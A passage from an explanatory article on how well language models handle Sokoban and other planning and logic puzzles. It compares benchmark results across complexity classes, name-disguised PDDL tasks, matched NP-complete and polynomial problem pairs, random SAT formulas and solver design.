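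Of the 140 turn-by-turn attempts that failed across both models and both kinds of input, 131 ended in a deadlock. Neither model did clearly worse when allowed up to seven moves between views of the board, which also suggests that tracking was no longer the main problem. These two models read the board and apply the rules almost without error, so for them GridProbe comes close to isolating failures of search.

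*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) seems to contradict this. It examines failed attempts at Sokoban and MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, by agents that pursue assigned sub-goals. A language model judged that 85.0% of the failures involved incompatible beliefs about the state of the game, and only 8.4% a lack of ability to plan or carry out moves. But the judge could choose the lack-of-ability label only when it found neither incompatible beliefs nor a failure to pursue the sub-goal, so bad planning may have contributed to many of the other failures. GridProbe's labels are more reliable because a program proves each deadlock.

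GPT-6.1 solved fewer levels when there were more boxes. When given the board as text and asked for a single answer, it solved 58 of the 75 levels with one box, 51 with two and 40 with three. When given images, it solved 59, 46 and 34. Levels with more boxes also tend to have longer solutions, so these results don't separate the difficulty of searching from the difficulty of writing a long answer without a mistake.

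Many of the fatal pushes could also have been avoided without looking far ahead. Of GPT-6.1's 37 deadlocks in single answers from images, 13 were boxes in corners and 11 were boxes against a wall with no target along it. Only ten were positions that took a full search to recognise as unsolvable. Zhang and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for turn-by-turn play, so it isn't clear how far ahead the models would have had to look to avoid the failures that remained there.

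The strongest models made these bad pushes in small state spaces. With at most three boxes, even the largest level has no more than about 2.5 million positions.

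## Eight planning domains: is Sokoban harder for models than problems proved easy?

To tell whether Sokoban's complexity class makes it harder for models than other puzzles, we need scores from the same models on several kinds of puzzle, including some that are easy in theory. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares models on eight kinds of planning problem, called domains. One is Sokoban. Each of the other seven has a simple algorithm that finds a solution in polynomial time.

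The domains come from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs that Seipp helped to organise. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks per domain, 360 in all, similar in size to the competition's. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools. The November 2025 version of the study covers DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and a 2026 revision adds older and newer models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Classical planners ran on the same tasks for comparison, with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

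### A Sokoban push in a planning language

Models and planners received the same descriptions, in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description consists of a domain file, which defines the possible actions, and a task file, which lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the goal. A Sokoban push could look like this:

```
(:action push
 :parameters (?box ?a ?b ?c ?dir)
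 :precondition (and (player-at ?a) (box-at ?box ?b) (empty ?c)
                    (next ?a ?b ?dir) (next ?b ?c ?dir))
 :effect (and (player-at ?b) (box-at ?box ?c) (empty ?a)
              (not (player-at ?a)) (not (box-at ?box ?b))
              (not (empty ?c))))
```

The names with question marks stand for a box, three squares and a direction. Before the push, the player must be on square a, the box on b, and c must be empty and lie straight ahead. Afterwards the player is on b and the box on c. Pulling is impossible because the file doesn't define an action for it. Walls are squares that the task file leaves out.

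For the corridor `#@$.#`, the task file would list three squares, the links between them, the positions of player and box, and the goal `(box-at box1 s3)`. The plan is one line, `(push box1 s1 s2 s3 right)`.

The prompt also contained a checklist of common mistakes and two solved tasks from other domains. A program called VAL then checked every plan. A plan counted as correct if each action was possible when it was taken and the goal held at the end. It didn't have to be the shortest plan.

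This format names every square, so a model doesn't have to count characters along a row, a task that caused many of the failures in SokoBench. But the model isn't given a map of the board and has to work out the layout from a list of which squares are next to each other.

### Recipes for seven of the domains

The IPC website (2023) calls a domain polynomial if some method solves all its tasks in polynomial time, not necessarily with the shortest plans. *IPC 2023*, the competition slides by Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023), gives such a method for every domain except Sokoban. In Blocksworld, for example, the method is to take apart every stack that isn't already right and then rebuild the stacks in the order the goal requires.

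The method for solving Rovers is less obvious. Planetary vehicles must collect soil and rock samples, take photographs and send the data to a lander, but some vehicles lack certain instruments or can't reach certain places. Helmert (2006) notes in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* that a program can find a plan in polynomial time by handling one goal at a time. This approach fails in Sokoban because a box on its target may block the way for the next one.

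Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in Blocksworld, Rovers and Miconic, where an elevator carries passengers. Helmert credits the Blocksworld proof to Gupta and Nau. The competition slides also rate how close a fast method can come to the shortest plan. The ratings for Miconic and Rovers come from *Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks*, by Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger, but those for Childsnack, Floortile, Spanner and Transport are only hypotheses. This uncertainty matters little here because the models could give any valid plan, and the recipes produce one.

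Sokoban has no such recipe unless P equals PSPACE. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) extends this to certain policies that can also try alternatives. These policies always produce plans of polynomial length, so one that solved every solvable Sokoban level would put the game in NP, making NP equal to PSPACE. No policy of this kind can solve Tower of Hanoi, because the puzzle's plans are too long.

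### Scores by domain

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and the best classical planner solved 234. But in Sokoban, the planner solved 22 of the 45 levels and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as badly in Rovers, with only 16 tasks solved, but it solved all 45 in Spanner.

The three models in the 2025 version show a similar pattern. LAMA is a widely used classical planner.

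| Domain | What the plan must do | Finding any plan | LAMA | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | collect spanners, tighten nuts | polynomial | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches | polynomial | 18 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| Miconic | carry elevator passengers | polynomial | 45 | 27 | 23 | 35 |
| Transport | deliver packages by vehicle | polynomial | 33 | 16 | 22 | 27 |
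| Blocksworld | rearrange stacks of blocks | polynomial | 28 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Sokoban | push boxes onto targets | PSPACE-complete | 21 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Rovers | collect samples and images | polynomial | 34 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| Floortile | paint a floor in a pattern | polynomial | 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | | | 204 | 157 | 155 | 205 |

All three models solved fewer tasks in Rovers and Floortile than in Sokoban, although plans in both domains can be found in polynomial time. Complexity class doesn't predict LAMA's scores either, since LAMA did better in Sokoban than in Floortile, Spanner or Childsnack.

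Spanner, like Sokoban, allows irreversible mistakes. A worker walks along a one-way corridor towards a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners on the way, and each spanner breaks after one use. A worker who arrives with too few can't go back. LAMA solved only 15 of these tasks, probably because its estimates ignore that spanners break. GPT-5 solved them all, so irreversible moves alone don't make a domain hard for models. A model can avoid every dead end in Spanner by picking up each spanner it passes, but no equally simple rule avoids all deadlocks in Sokoban.

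The order of moves also matters in Floortile, because robots can't cross tiles they have already painted. Its recipe needs more care than Spanner's, since the robots have to line up in a corner, work downwards in step and switch between black and white.

### Task sizes that don't match

These scores rule out the prediction that models will do worse in a PSPACE-complete domain than in every polynomial one, regardless of task size. They don't show whether Sokoban is harder than Rovers at the same size, because the tasks have no common measure of size. The Sokoban levels have 1 to 78 boxes, the Rovers tasks have 1 to 29 vehicles, and the Spanner tasks have 1 to 474 spanners.

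The competition used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard test tasks. Its easy Sokoban levels have at most four boxes on grids up to 13 squares wide, while the hard ones have 40 to 80 boxes on grids 60 to 100 squares wide. If the new levels follow the same mix, 15 of the 45 are easy, and a model that solved only those would score 15. The same model could have scored far higher if the hard levels had been smaller.

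The length of a task's description may affect how hard it is for a model as much as the search does. A 100-by-100 grid without walls has 39,600 links between neighbouring squares, counting both directions. If the task file lists each link, as in the example above, at about ten tokens each, the model has to read almost 400,000 tokens before planning a move. The competition's largest Rovers tasks have 200 waypoints, which form 19,900 pairs, and a route or line of sight may connect any pair. A Spanner corridor with 100 locations needs only about 100 links. Sokoban and Rovers may therefore have similar scores partly because both can have very long descriptions.

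The organisers' choice of task sizes may also hide an effect of the complexity class. According to Seipp and Segovia-Aguas, the planner LAMA can solve most of the easy tasks and many of the medium ones. If the organisers kept tasks smaller in domains where planners struggle, those domains would look easier than they are. For example, Blocksworld tasks in the competition have up to 500 blocks, while Sokoban levels have at most 80 boxes.

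The Sokoban levels also differ from those in the hardness proofs. The competition's generator moves the player to one box after another, pushes each up to a maximum number of moves, and then adds walls only on squares that this tour never visited. Such a level always has a solution of polynomial length, as do levels made by playing backwards. According to the organisers' description, that solution also finishes with each box before starting on the next. The player still has to find a suitable order and route, and even the best planner failed on half the levels. But if the new levels come from the same generator, the study doesn't test Sokoban at its hardest.

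The theorem also concerns deciding whether a level has a solution, which for a model is a different task from solving it. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, researchers added an impossible requirement to 100 small Blocksworld tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview had solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks, but it recognised 27% of the altered ones as unsolvable and wrote a full but impossible plan for 54%.

Because Sokoban is its only PSPACE-complete domain, the study also can't separate the effect of PSPACE-completeness from the effects of Sokoban's other features. Adding other hard domains from earlier planning competitions could help. Helmert proved that Airport, in which aircraft must move along taxiways without blocking one another, is PSPACE-complete, using a sliding-token puzzle that Hearn and Demaine had already proved hard. Planning in the card game FreeCell is NP-complete when the deck can grow.

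### Valid plans of more than a thousand steps

GPT-5 produced a valid plan with 1,729 steps, and the 2025 version of the study already contained several with more than 500. Under the formula (1 − *p*)ᴸ from the previous section, a model that gets 1% of its steps wrong would complete 1,729 steps about once in 35 million attempts, and one that gets 0.1% wrong would succeed 18% of the time. The longest success among hundreds of attempts is partly luck, but GPT-5's error rate on that kind of task must have been very low.

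Plan length is therefore a poor explanation for the low Sokoban scores. The competition's largest Spanner tasks have up to 250 nuts, and the worker must pick up a spanner for each one, so a plan for 250 nuts takes at least 500 steps. LAMA's longest Sokoban plan has 860 steps. A Spanner plan mostly repeats two actions with different object names, while a Sokoban player may have to decide at any step which box to move and from which side. Long plans are therefore strong evidence that a model can track a changing situation, but weaker evidence that it can search.

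The models also use far more computing power than the planners. LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, whereas Corrêa and colleagues say DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB. Their GPT-5 experiments for the 2025 version cost about $100.

### Replacing every name with a random string

A model may solve a task partly because words such as "push" and "box" tell it what the actions mean. To remove these clues, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, objects and kinds of facts with random strings. The push might then begin like this:

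```
(:action qzvd
 :parameters (?x1 ?x2 ?x3 ?x4 ?x5)
 :precondition (and (mfk ?x2) (wou ?x1 ?x3) (tbe ?x4)
                    (gry ?x2 ?x3 ?x5) (gry ?x3 ?x4 ?x5))
```

Replacing the ordinary names with random strings doesn't change the puzzle, and LAMA solved as many tasks as before, but the models' scores changed a great deal in some domains. In each pair in this table, the first number is the score with ordinary names and the second is the score with random strings.

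| Domain | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 38 → 34 | 30 → 39 | 45 → 38 |
| Childsnack | 33 → 28 | 38 → 25 | 38 → 33 |
| Miconic | 27 → 14 | 23 → 9 | 35 → 28 |
| Transport | 16 → 9 | 22 → 27 | 27 → 21 |
| Blocksworld | 19 → 3 | 21 → 28 | 21 → 12 |
| Sokoban | 10 → 0 | 9 → 5 | 15 → 7 |
| Rovers | 9 → 5 | 6 → 8 | 14 → 10 |
| Floortile | 5 → 0 | 6 → 5 | 10 → 3 |
| Total | 157 → 93 | 155 → 146 | 205 → 152 |

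DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 did worse in every domain when random strings replaced the ordinary names. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in four of the eight, and it used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks it solved. The extra reasoning may explain some of its gains, but each model had only one attempt per task, so chance probably moved the scores by several tasks in either direction. In Sokoban, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 levels with ordinary names and 14 with random strings.

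Complexity can't explain these losses. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) made the same point in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* by gradually renaming the terms in small Blocksworld tasks. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with every term renamed, although the shortest plans stayed the same. The model never refused a task, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible at that point in the plan, which suggests it applied the rules less reliably.

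Older models were far more sensitive to names. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of 600 small Blocksworld tasks but only 0.8% of the same tasks with the disguised names used in Mystery Blocksworld. o1-preview's score fell from 97.8% to 52.8%. The researchers suspected that the training data might have included those disguised names, so they replaced them with random strings, and o1-preview solved 37.3%. The further drop is consistent with their suspicion, but they had also changed the prompt format.

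On the same researchers' small Sokoban levels, o1-preview's score rose from 12.7% to 43.6% when a program checked its plans and sent it feedback for several rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 levels from a set whose levels have up to 78 boxes. This is clearly an advance on o1-preview's unaided score, though the two sets of levels are too different for a direct comparison.

### Recognising Sokoban behind the disguise

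In its reasoning traces, Gemini identified the disguised game as Sokoban from its structure alone. Much of that structure remains after the names are replaced with random strings. In the disguised push action, the relation "gry" links one object to a second and the second to a third, with the same last term both times, so the three objects lie in a row. Something on the first object moves to the second, and something on the second moves to the third. Few other well-known puzzles contain such an action.

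Gemini recognised Sokoban, so its training data must have covered the game, and possibly its PDDL version too. A Sokoban generator was part of the 2008 competition, and the tasks and code from 2023 are online. But recognition is not evidence that Gemini was trained on these particular levels or their solutions. Corrêa and colleagues generated the levels for the study, which protects better against memorised answers than the large number of positions that *lmgame-Bench* relies on.

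The disguise is a weaker test of reasoning without prior knowledge if a model recognizes the game, because the model can then translate the strings back into boxes and squares and apply tactics it has already learned. Gemini 3.1 Pro's almost unchanged score therefore shows that it does not need the names, but not that it can plan equally well in an unfamiliar game. Identifying the game from a list of meaningless relations still takes considerable abstraction.

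GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 may have lost more levels because they didn't recognise the game, or because they recognised it but kept confusing the strings. Their scores don't show which. DeepSeek-R1's fall from ten levels to none is too large to be chance, while GPT-5's fall from 15 to 7 is less conclusive. Nobody seems to have published results on disguised Sokoban for models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

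Changing a rule as well as the names would make a stronger test. Games in which the player pulls boxes instead of pushing them can also be PSPACE-complete, and they are much less familiar. In these games a box in a corner is not necessarily stuck, because the player can stand next to it and pull it out along the wall. A model that relied on remembered Sokoban tactics would needlessly avoid putting boxes in corners, but one that worked from the description would not.

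## Matched easy and hard problem classes: does the class itself predict failure?

Sokoban differs from the other seven planning domains in many ways besides its complexity class, so a fairer test compares problems that are nearly identical except for their class. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 12 such pairs, and every model did worse on the NP-complete versions. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 unrelated tasks and found almost no link between a task's time complexity and the number of tokens models use on it. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the choice of test inputs.

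### Twelve pairs of problems

The earlier exam timetable example shows how small the difference within a pair can be. Fitting exams into three time slots is NP-complete, but with two slots the problem is easy. Once any exam is placed in the morning, every exam that shares a student with it must go in the afternoon, every exam that clashes with those must go in the morning, and so on, without any guessing. The pizza puzzle also becomes easy if each friend names two wishes instead of three (2-SAT), because whenever one of a friend's wishes fails, the other has to come true.

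The table lists all 12 pairs, with the average score of the 12 models on each version.

| Task | NP-complete version | Polynomial version | NP-complete score | Polynomial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph (the timetable) | three colours | two colours | 40.0% | 74.7% |
| Satisfy every clause (the pizza) | three wishes each | two wishes each | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| Match items without overlap | triples | pairs | 64.4% | 69.6% |
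| Find a set of compatible or conflicting items | any conflicts | overlapping time intervals | 51.3% | 84.3% |
| Connect points cheaply | only some points | all points | 32.8% | 68.3% |
| Schedule jobs on machines | each job has its own route | two machines, same order | 28.6% | 73.6% |
| Cover every element exactly once | sets of three | sets of two | 21.0% | 62.2% |
| Line up points to keep links short | any graph | trees | 20.1% | 45.5% |
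| Route goods through a network | several kinds of goods | one kind | 33.7% | 54.3% |
| Colour the links of a graph | three links at every point | two-sided graphs | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Cut a network apart | separate three or more points | separate two points | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Schedule tasks that depend on others | several machines | one machine | 36.8% | 78.6% |

A model might recognise such problems from their textbook wording. To prevent this, Sayeedi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro disguise each one as a practical task, such as routing trains or planning a kitchen's work. Four other models tried to solve each version, and Gemini revised it for up to ten rounds until all four failed.

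Each rewrite had to keep the original problem's answers and complexity class. Software ran a reference solution on the examples, checked that the limits on the input had not changed, and searched for giveaway terms. A model outside the group of four had to solve the rewritten problem on the basic tests, and another model graded its clarity and faithfulness. Three students then checked a sample of 480 rewrites, and the researchers removed the 20 that a majority judged unfaithful. The rewrites that the students didn't check probably contain a similar share of unfaithful ones. The final set has 2,114 problem statements.

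For each problem statement, the tested models wrote one Python program instead of solving individual instances. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test, including tests with large inputs.

| Model | NP-complete | Polynomial | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.4% | 94.4% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.6% | 90.5% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.8% | 90.3% | 32.5 |
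| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39.5% | 80.7% | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.3% | 76.4% | 37.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 32.3% | 72.8% | 40.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.4% | 43.5% | 17.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.0% | 41.5% | 16.5 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 23.1% | 51.1% | 28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 21.4% | 32.5% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.2% | 75.5% | 54.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.3% | 16.4% | 9.1 |
| Average | 35.4% | 63.8% | 28.4 |

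Each of the 12 models was tested on 12 pairs, and the NP-complete version had the lower score in 137 of the 144 comparisons. The gaps were smallest for weak models that failed most problems of both kinds.

Polynomial problems can still be hard for the models. In the polynomial version of link colouring, a solution always exists, but the models' programs rarely constructed one. The average score was 26.7%, lower than on eight of the 12 NP-complete problems.

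### What the gap measures

Some of the gap comes from how the tests were designed. A few use NP-complete instances so large that no known exact method could finish. In one Steiner tree test (connecting some of the points cheaply), a program had to connect 120 points in a network of 180. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose a well-known exact method that needs a table with 2¹²⁰ entries for every point in the network, and the program crashed. It also misread the input, so it would have failed on small networks too. In another test, the same model wrote a correct search for covering 165 elements with triples, but it ran out of time. Polynomial problems of similar size don't have this obstacle, so the class predicts failure partly because the designers chose inputs large enough to make exact methods impractical on the NP-complete problems.

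Raising the time limit from one second to ten added only 3.4 points to the average NP-complete score. Sayeedi and colleagues argue from this that running time is not the main obstacle, but exponential-time programs gain little from extra time. If a program's running time doubles with each added element, ten times as much time lets it handle only about three more elements.

The types of failure are better evidence for their view. Among failed tests on NP-complete problems, an estimated 44.1% ended in a crash, 33.2% gave a wrong answer and 22.7% ran out of time. Nearly half of the crashes came from invalid Python, for example because the model had reached its token limit or mixed prose into the code. Complexity theory does not explain these syntax errors, but it may explain some of the wrong answers, since a model that knows no fast exact method may use a shortcut that works only on small inputs.

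Wording mattered about as much as class. Before Gemini rewrote the problems to disguise them, the models averaged 86.0% on the polynomial versions and 61.4% on the NP-complete ones. On the final rewrites, they averaged 56.4% and 41.9%. Disguising the polynomial problems lowered the average by 29.6 points, more than the original 24.6-point gap between the classes. On 2-SAT, the score fell from 94.0% to about 45%, below the score on the disguised 3-SAT problems. After the rewrites, the polynomial version was also harder than the NP-complete one for matching, link colouring, and compatible or conflicting items.

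The gap narrowed partly because of the procedure. Gemini kept rewriting a problem as long as any of the four models could solve it, so the polynomial problems went through more rounds, 6.6 on average against 5.0. A large gap still remained in most pairs, and this is the strongest evidence that a problem's class can affect how well models do.

### Tokens and time complexity

Wu and colleagues asked whether models write more tokens on problems that take conventional programs longer. They gave five open models lists of 10 to 100 items and did not let them run code. The 12 tasks ranged from finding the largest sum of neighbouring numbers, which a program can do in one pass through the list, to subset sum, an NP-complete problem in which the model must pick numbers that add up exactly to a target.

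The researchers ranked the tasks by worst-case running time and by average answer length, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. A value of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations for the five models ranged from 0.008 to 0.213.

| Task | Worst-case time for a program | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Find four numbers with a given sum | *n*³ | 1,968 |
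| Subset sum | exponential | 3,508 |
| Largest sum of neighbouring numbers | *n* | 4,411 |
| Sorting | *n* log *n* | 5,466 |
| Find four numbers with a sum closest to a target | *n*³ | 10,926 |
| Knapsack | *n* × capacity | 12,421 |

Sorting took more tokens than subset sum, although sorting is far easier in theory. A sorted list of 100 numbers is a long answer, and each number in it is a chance to make a mistake.

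The subset-sum instances were probably easy. The paper's sample list contains only numbers below 100. If the longer lists do too, a list of 80 numbers has about 10²⁴ subsets but fewer than 8,000 possible totals, so a typical target has more than 10²⁰ solutions. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers can be very large. With small numbers, a program can solve it quickly by keeping a table of reachable totals. The number puzzle behind the Tetris proof, by contrast, stays hard even when its numbers are written in tally marks.

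The two tasks that involve choosing four numbers have the same worst-case running time, but one took more than five times as many tokens. A model looking for a given sum can stop at the first match, but to find the closest sum it has to rule out any closer one. The sliding-tile puzzle has a similar difference between finding any solution and finding the shortest one.

The correlations are less conclusive than they look. With only 12 tasks, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.59 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate link. The ranking also treats two closely related problems, knapsack and subset sum, differently. In knapsack, the goal is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Both problems are NP-hard but have a fast method when the numbers are small. Wu and colleagues ranked knapsack by the fast method's running time but subset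 sum by an exponential one. Knapsack took the most tokens of any task, so treating the two alike could have raised the correlation.

### Measuring difficulty by accuracy and budget

As an alternative to time complexity, Wu and colleagues propose a measure that they call LLM Complexity. A model first writes up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning about a problem. The researchers cut this text off at various lengths from 1,000 tokens upwards, and have the model answer from each shortened version. They then plot accuracy against the logarithm of the token budget and calculate

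LLM Complexity = 1 − (area under the accuracy curve) / (log 16,000 − log 1,000)

The score ranges from 0, for a task that the model always solves within 1,000 tokens, to 1, for a task that it never solves. If accuracy jumped from 0 to 100% at 4,000 tokens, the score would be 0.5, because 4,000 is halfway between 1,000 and 16,000 on a logarithmic scale. But the score is also 0.5 if the model answers half the questions correctly at every budget, so it can't distinguish tasks that need long reasoning from tasks that a model often gets wrong however long it reasons.

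Across the five models, the rankings of the 12 tasks by this measure had an average correlation of 0.834, almost the same as the correlation for rankings by answer length alone (0.836). The new measure was more stable when the researchers changed the prompt. It correlated more closely with the length of the correct answer (0.60) than with worst-case running time (0.28).

### Programs for all inputs and answers to one

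The two studies set different tasks. Sayeedi and colleagues tested programs, which must work on every input they might receive, and deliberately included inputs on which slow methods fail. This is close to what a complexity class describes, since it too concerns all of a problem's inputs. The models in Wu and colleagues' experiment had to answer only one list at a time, and many of the lists allowed shortcuts. Their main comparison also concerned the length of the answers, which is a poor measure of failure because a model can fail a hard problem in very few tokens. Sayeedi and colleagues measured whether the programs worked.

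Matching the easy and hard problems also matters. Both versions of a timetable problem have answers of about the same length, whereas sorting and subset sum differ in answer length, familiarity and number of correct answers. These differences can easily hide an effect of class.

### The hardest formulas of a hard problem

Researchers can also keep the class fixed and vary the difficulty of the instances. Random 3-SAT is convenient for this because its hard instances lie near a threshold of 4.27 clauses per variable. Well below the threshold, a conventional solver soon finds a solution, and well above it, the solver soon proves that there is none. Near the threshold, the solver reaches most dead ends only after a long series of choices.

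Experiments had shown for decades that random formulas change sharply from satisfiable to unsatisfiable as the ratio of clauses to variables rises, but for 3-SAT nobody had proved that the change happens at one fixed ratio as formulas grow. Gamarnik (2026) reports in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* that Carenini recently proved it, and that an internal OpenAI model did so shortly afterwards.

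*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both sides of the threshold. In a prompt nearly the same as the pizza puzzle, models had to choose dishes so that everyone at the table got at least one wish. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 had high accuracy at easy ratios, but it fell to about 10% near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the test, did better near the threshold than the others did on easy formulas.

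These formulas had at most ten variables, so each had at most 1,024 possible menus, which a computer can check instantly. The fall in accuracy may mostly reflect how often a guess succeeds. With ten dishes and 20 guests, about 7% of menus satisfy everyone on average, compared with only about 0.3% with 43 guests, which is close to the threshold. Hazra and colleagues found that the models other than R1 did better on formulas with more solutions, even when the ratio was similar. Those models also did worse near the threshold of 2-SAT, which can be solved in polynomial time, so such a dip doesn't show that a problem is NP-complete.

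The pattern disappeared in a test with larger formulas. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) generated 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. A conventional solver made the most decisions near the threshold, as expected, but the number of decisions the models reported making did not peak there. Many models called nearly every formula satisfiable, which gives a high score without any search at low ratios, where most formulas are satisfiable.

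Other researchers have found the same bias. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B called 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable.

To remove the benefit of such guessing, Zhang, Chen and Chen paired almost identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so always answering "satisfiable" scores zero instead of 50%. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and o1 did very well on 2-SAT even with more than 50 variables, but on 3-SAT the models had great difficulty beyond about 25 variables. This agrees with the paired-problem study, even though the models here judged individual formulas instead of writing programs.

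### Formulas that are hard for solvers but not for models

Formulas near the threshold are harder to solve, but they also look different because they have a particular ratio of clauses to variables. A model could react to that ratio without doing any search. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, controlled for this by building formulas with nearly the same ratio but very different difficulty for a solver.

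Each formula describes a network whose links can be on or off, and specifies for each junction whether the number of active links must be odd or even. Each active link counts at two junctions, so the counts at all the junctions must add up to an even number. Verma chose requirements that add up to an odd number, so none of the formulas has a solution. A conventional solver does not use this argument, but it can still prove the contradiction quickly if the network is shaped like a ladder, though not if the links are more tangled. With about 60 variables, a solver reached a median of 5,550 dead ends on the tangled formulas and 117 on the ladders.

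If models struggled with the same problems as solvers, they would score higher on the ladders. Llama 3.3 scored 20 points higher on them and Mistral Large 3 scored 17 points higher, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 32 points lower. The average difference of 1.7 points was indistinguishable from zero. The models only had to say whether a solution exists, so their scores may partly reflect a tendency to favor one answer.

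Superficial changes could matter much more. Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in another family of unsatisfiable formulas, which left the logical problem unchanged. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7%, while Llama 4's hardly changed.

These results provide little evidence about models that reason at length. Verma excluded the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b from the main comparison because it gave no verdict on 78% of the formulas. In a follow-up on token use, a reasoning model with a limit of about 16,000 tokens wrote more on the ladders than on the tangled formulas. With twice the limit, there was no clear difference.

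### Twenty-one puzzles at four levels of difficulty

Ordinary logic puzzles of the same class can also differ in difficulty. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and three open models on 21 grid puzzles, including Sudoku. Each puzzle had five levels at each of four difficulty settings, and the models could not run code. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the trivial levels, 69.5% of the easy ones, 58.1% of the normal ones and 5.7% of the hard ones. None of the other three solved more than one of the 105 hard levels.

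Each puzzle had the same rules, and therefore the same complexity class, at every setting. The table shows how many of the five levels GPT-5 solved in four of the puzzles, with the board size in brackets.

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tents | 5 (4×4) | 5 (6×6) | 5 (8×8) | 0 (15×15) |
| Towers | 5 (3×3) | 5 (4×4) | 5 (5×5) | 0 (6×6) |
| Singles | 5 (2×2) | 5 (4×4) | 5 (5×5) | 1 (12×12) |
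| Rectangles | 0 (2×1) | 5 (5×5) | 4 (7×7) | 0 (15×15) |

In Towers, a relative of Sudoku, GPT-5 solved every level on a board of 25 squares but none on a board of 36. Not every failure reflects difficulty, however. In Rectangles, where the player divides the board into rectangles, GPT-5 failed all five levels on boards of two squares but solved all five on boards of 25. It may have misunderstood the answer format.

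Berdoz and colleagues list 14 of the puzzles as NP-complete and the complexity of the other seven as open. Based on their per-puzzle results, GPT-5 solved 83% of the trivial levels in the NP-complete group and 86% in the open group. On hard levels, it solved 5.7% in both groups. A puzzle listed as open may still be hard, and the label is wrong for at least one of them. Singles is better known as Hitori, which Hearn and Demaine proved NP-complete in their 2009 book. The study includes no puzzle known to be solvable in polynomial time, so it shows how much difficulty can vary within a class but not whether GPT-5's success rate would fall as sharply on larger boards of puzzles from an easy class.

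## Agents that write a solver instead of playing

Berdoz and colleagues didn't let GPT-5 run code on the grid puzzles, and most of the Sokoban tests described so far had the same rule. A model that can run code can write a program to do the search instead of searching in its reasoning tokens. Claude agents wrote all of Soksolv, a Sokoban solver that the programmer Andrew Healey released in November 2026. It solves more of the standard levels than any other published program.

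### How Sokoban programs search

A simple solver tries all four of the player's moves from every position. Serious solvers search over pushes instead, because walking alone doesn't move any boxes. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) explains the main techniques. Such a solver first finds every square the player can reach without pushing a box, then lists the pushes available from those squares. It treats two positions as the same if the boxes are on the same squares and the player can reach the same area.

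The small level at the beginning of the first section shows how much this saves. It has 12 floor squares and one box, so there are up to 132 positions if the player's exact square counts. The box never divides the room, so only the box's square matters, which leaves 12 positions. In six of these, the box can no longer reach a target because it is in a corner or against a wall with no target along it. A solver that discards them has six positions to consider. At the start it has four possible pushes, rejects the upward one, and finds a two-push solution.

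Solvers also store every position they have visited, so they don't repeat work when different sequences of pushes lead to the same position. In one of Healey's examples, 56 sequences of three pushes produce only 12 different positions.

A program can find the dead squares, those from which a box can never reach a target, once, before the search begins. The level Holland #68 has 19 of them among its 69 floor squares. Other deadlocks, such as the two-by-two blocks that serve as walls in Hearn and Demaine's proof, involve several boxes. Some are so hard to recognise that the program needs a separate search to confirm them, which is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes.

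Finally, solvers merge forced pushes. A box in a tunnel one square wide can only go straight, so the solver treats the whole passage as one choice. It therefore handles every SokoBench corridor as a single decision, including the long ones that all three models failed to solve.

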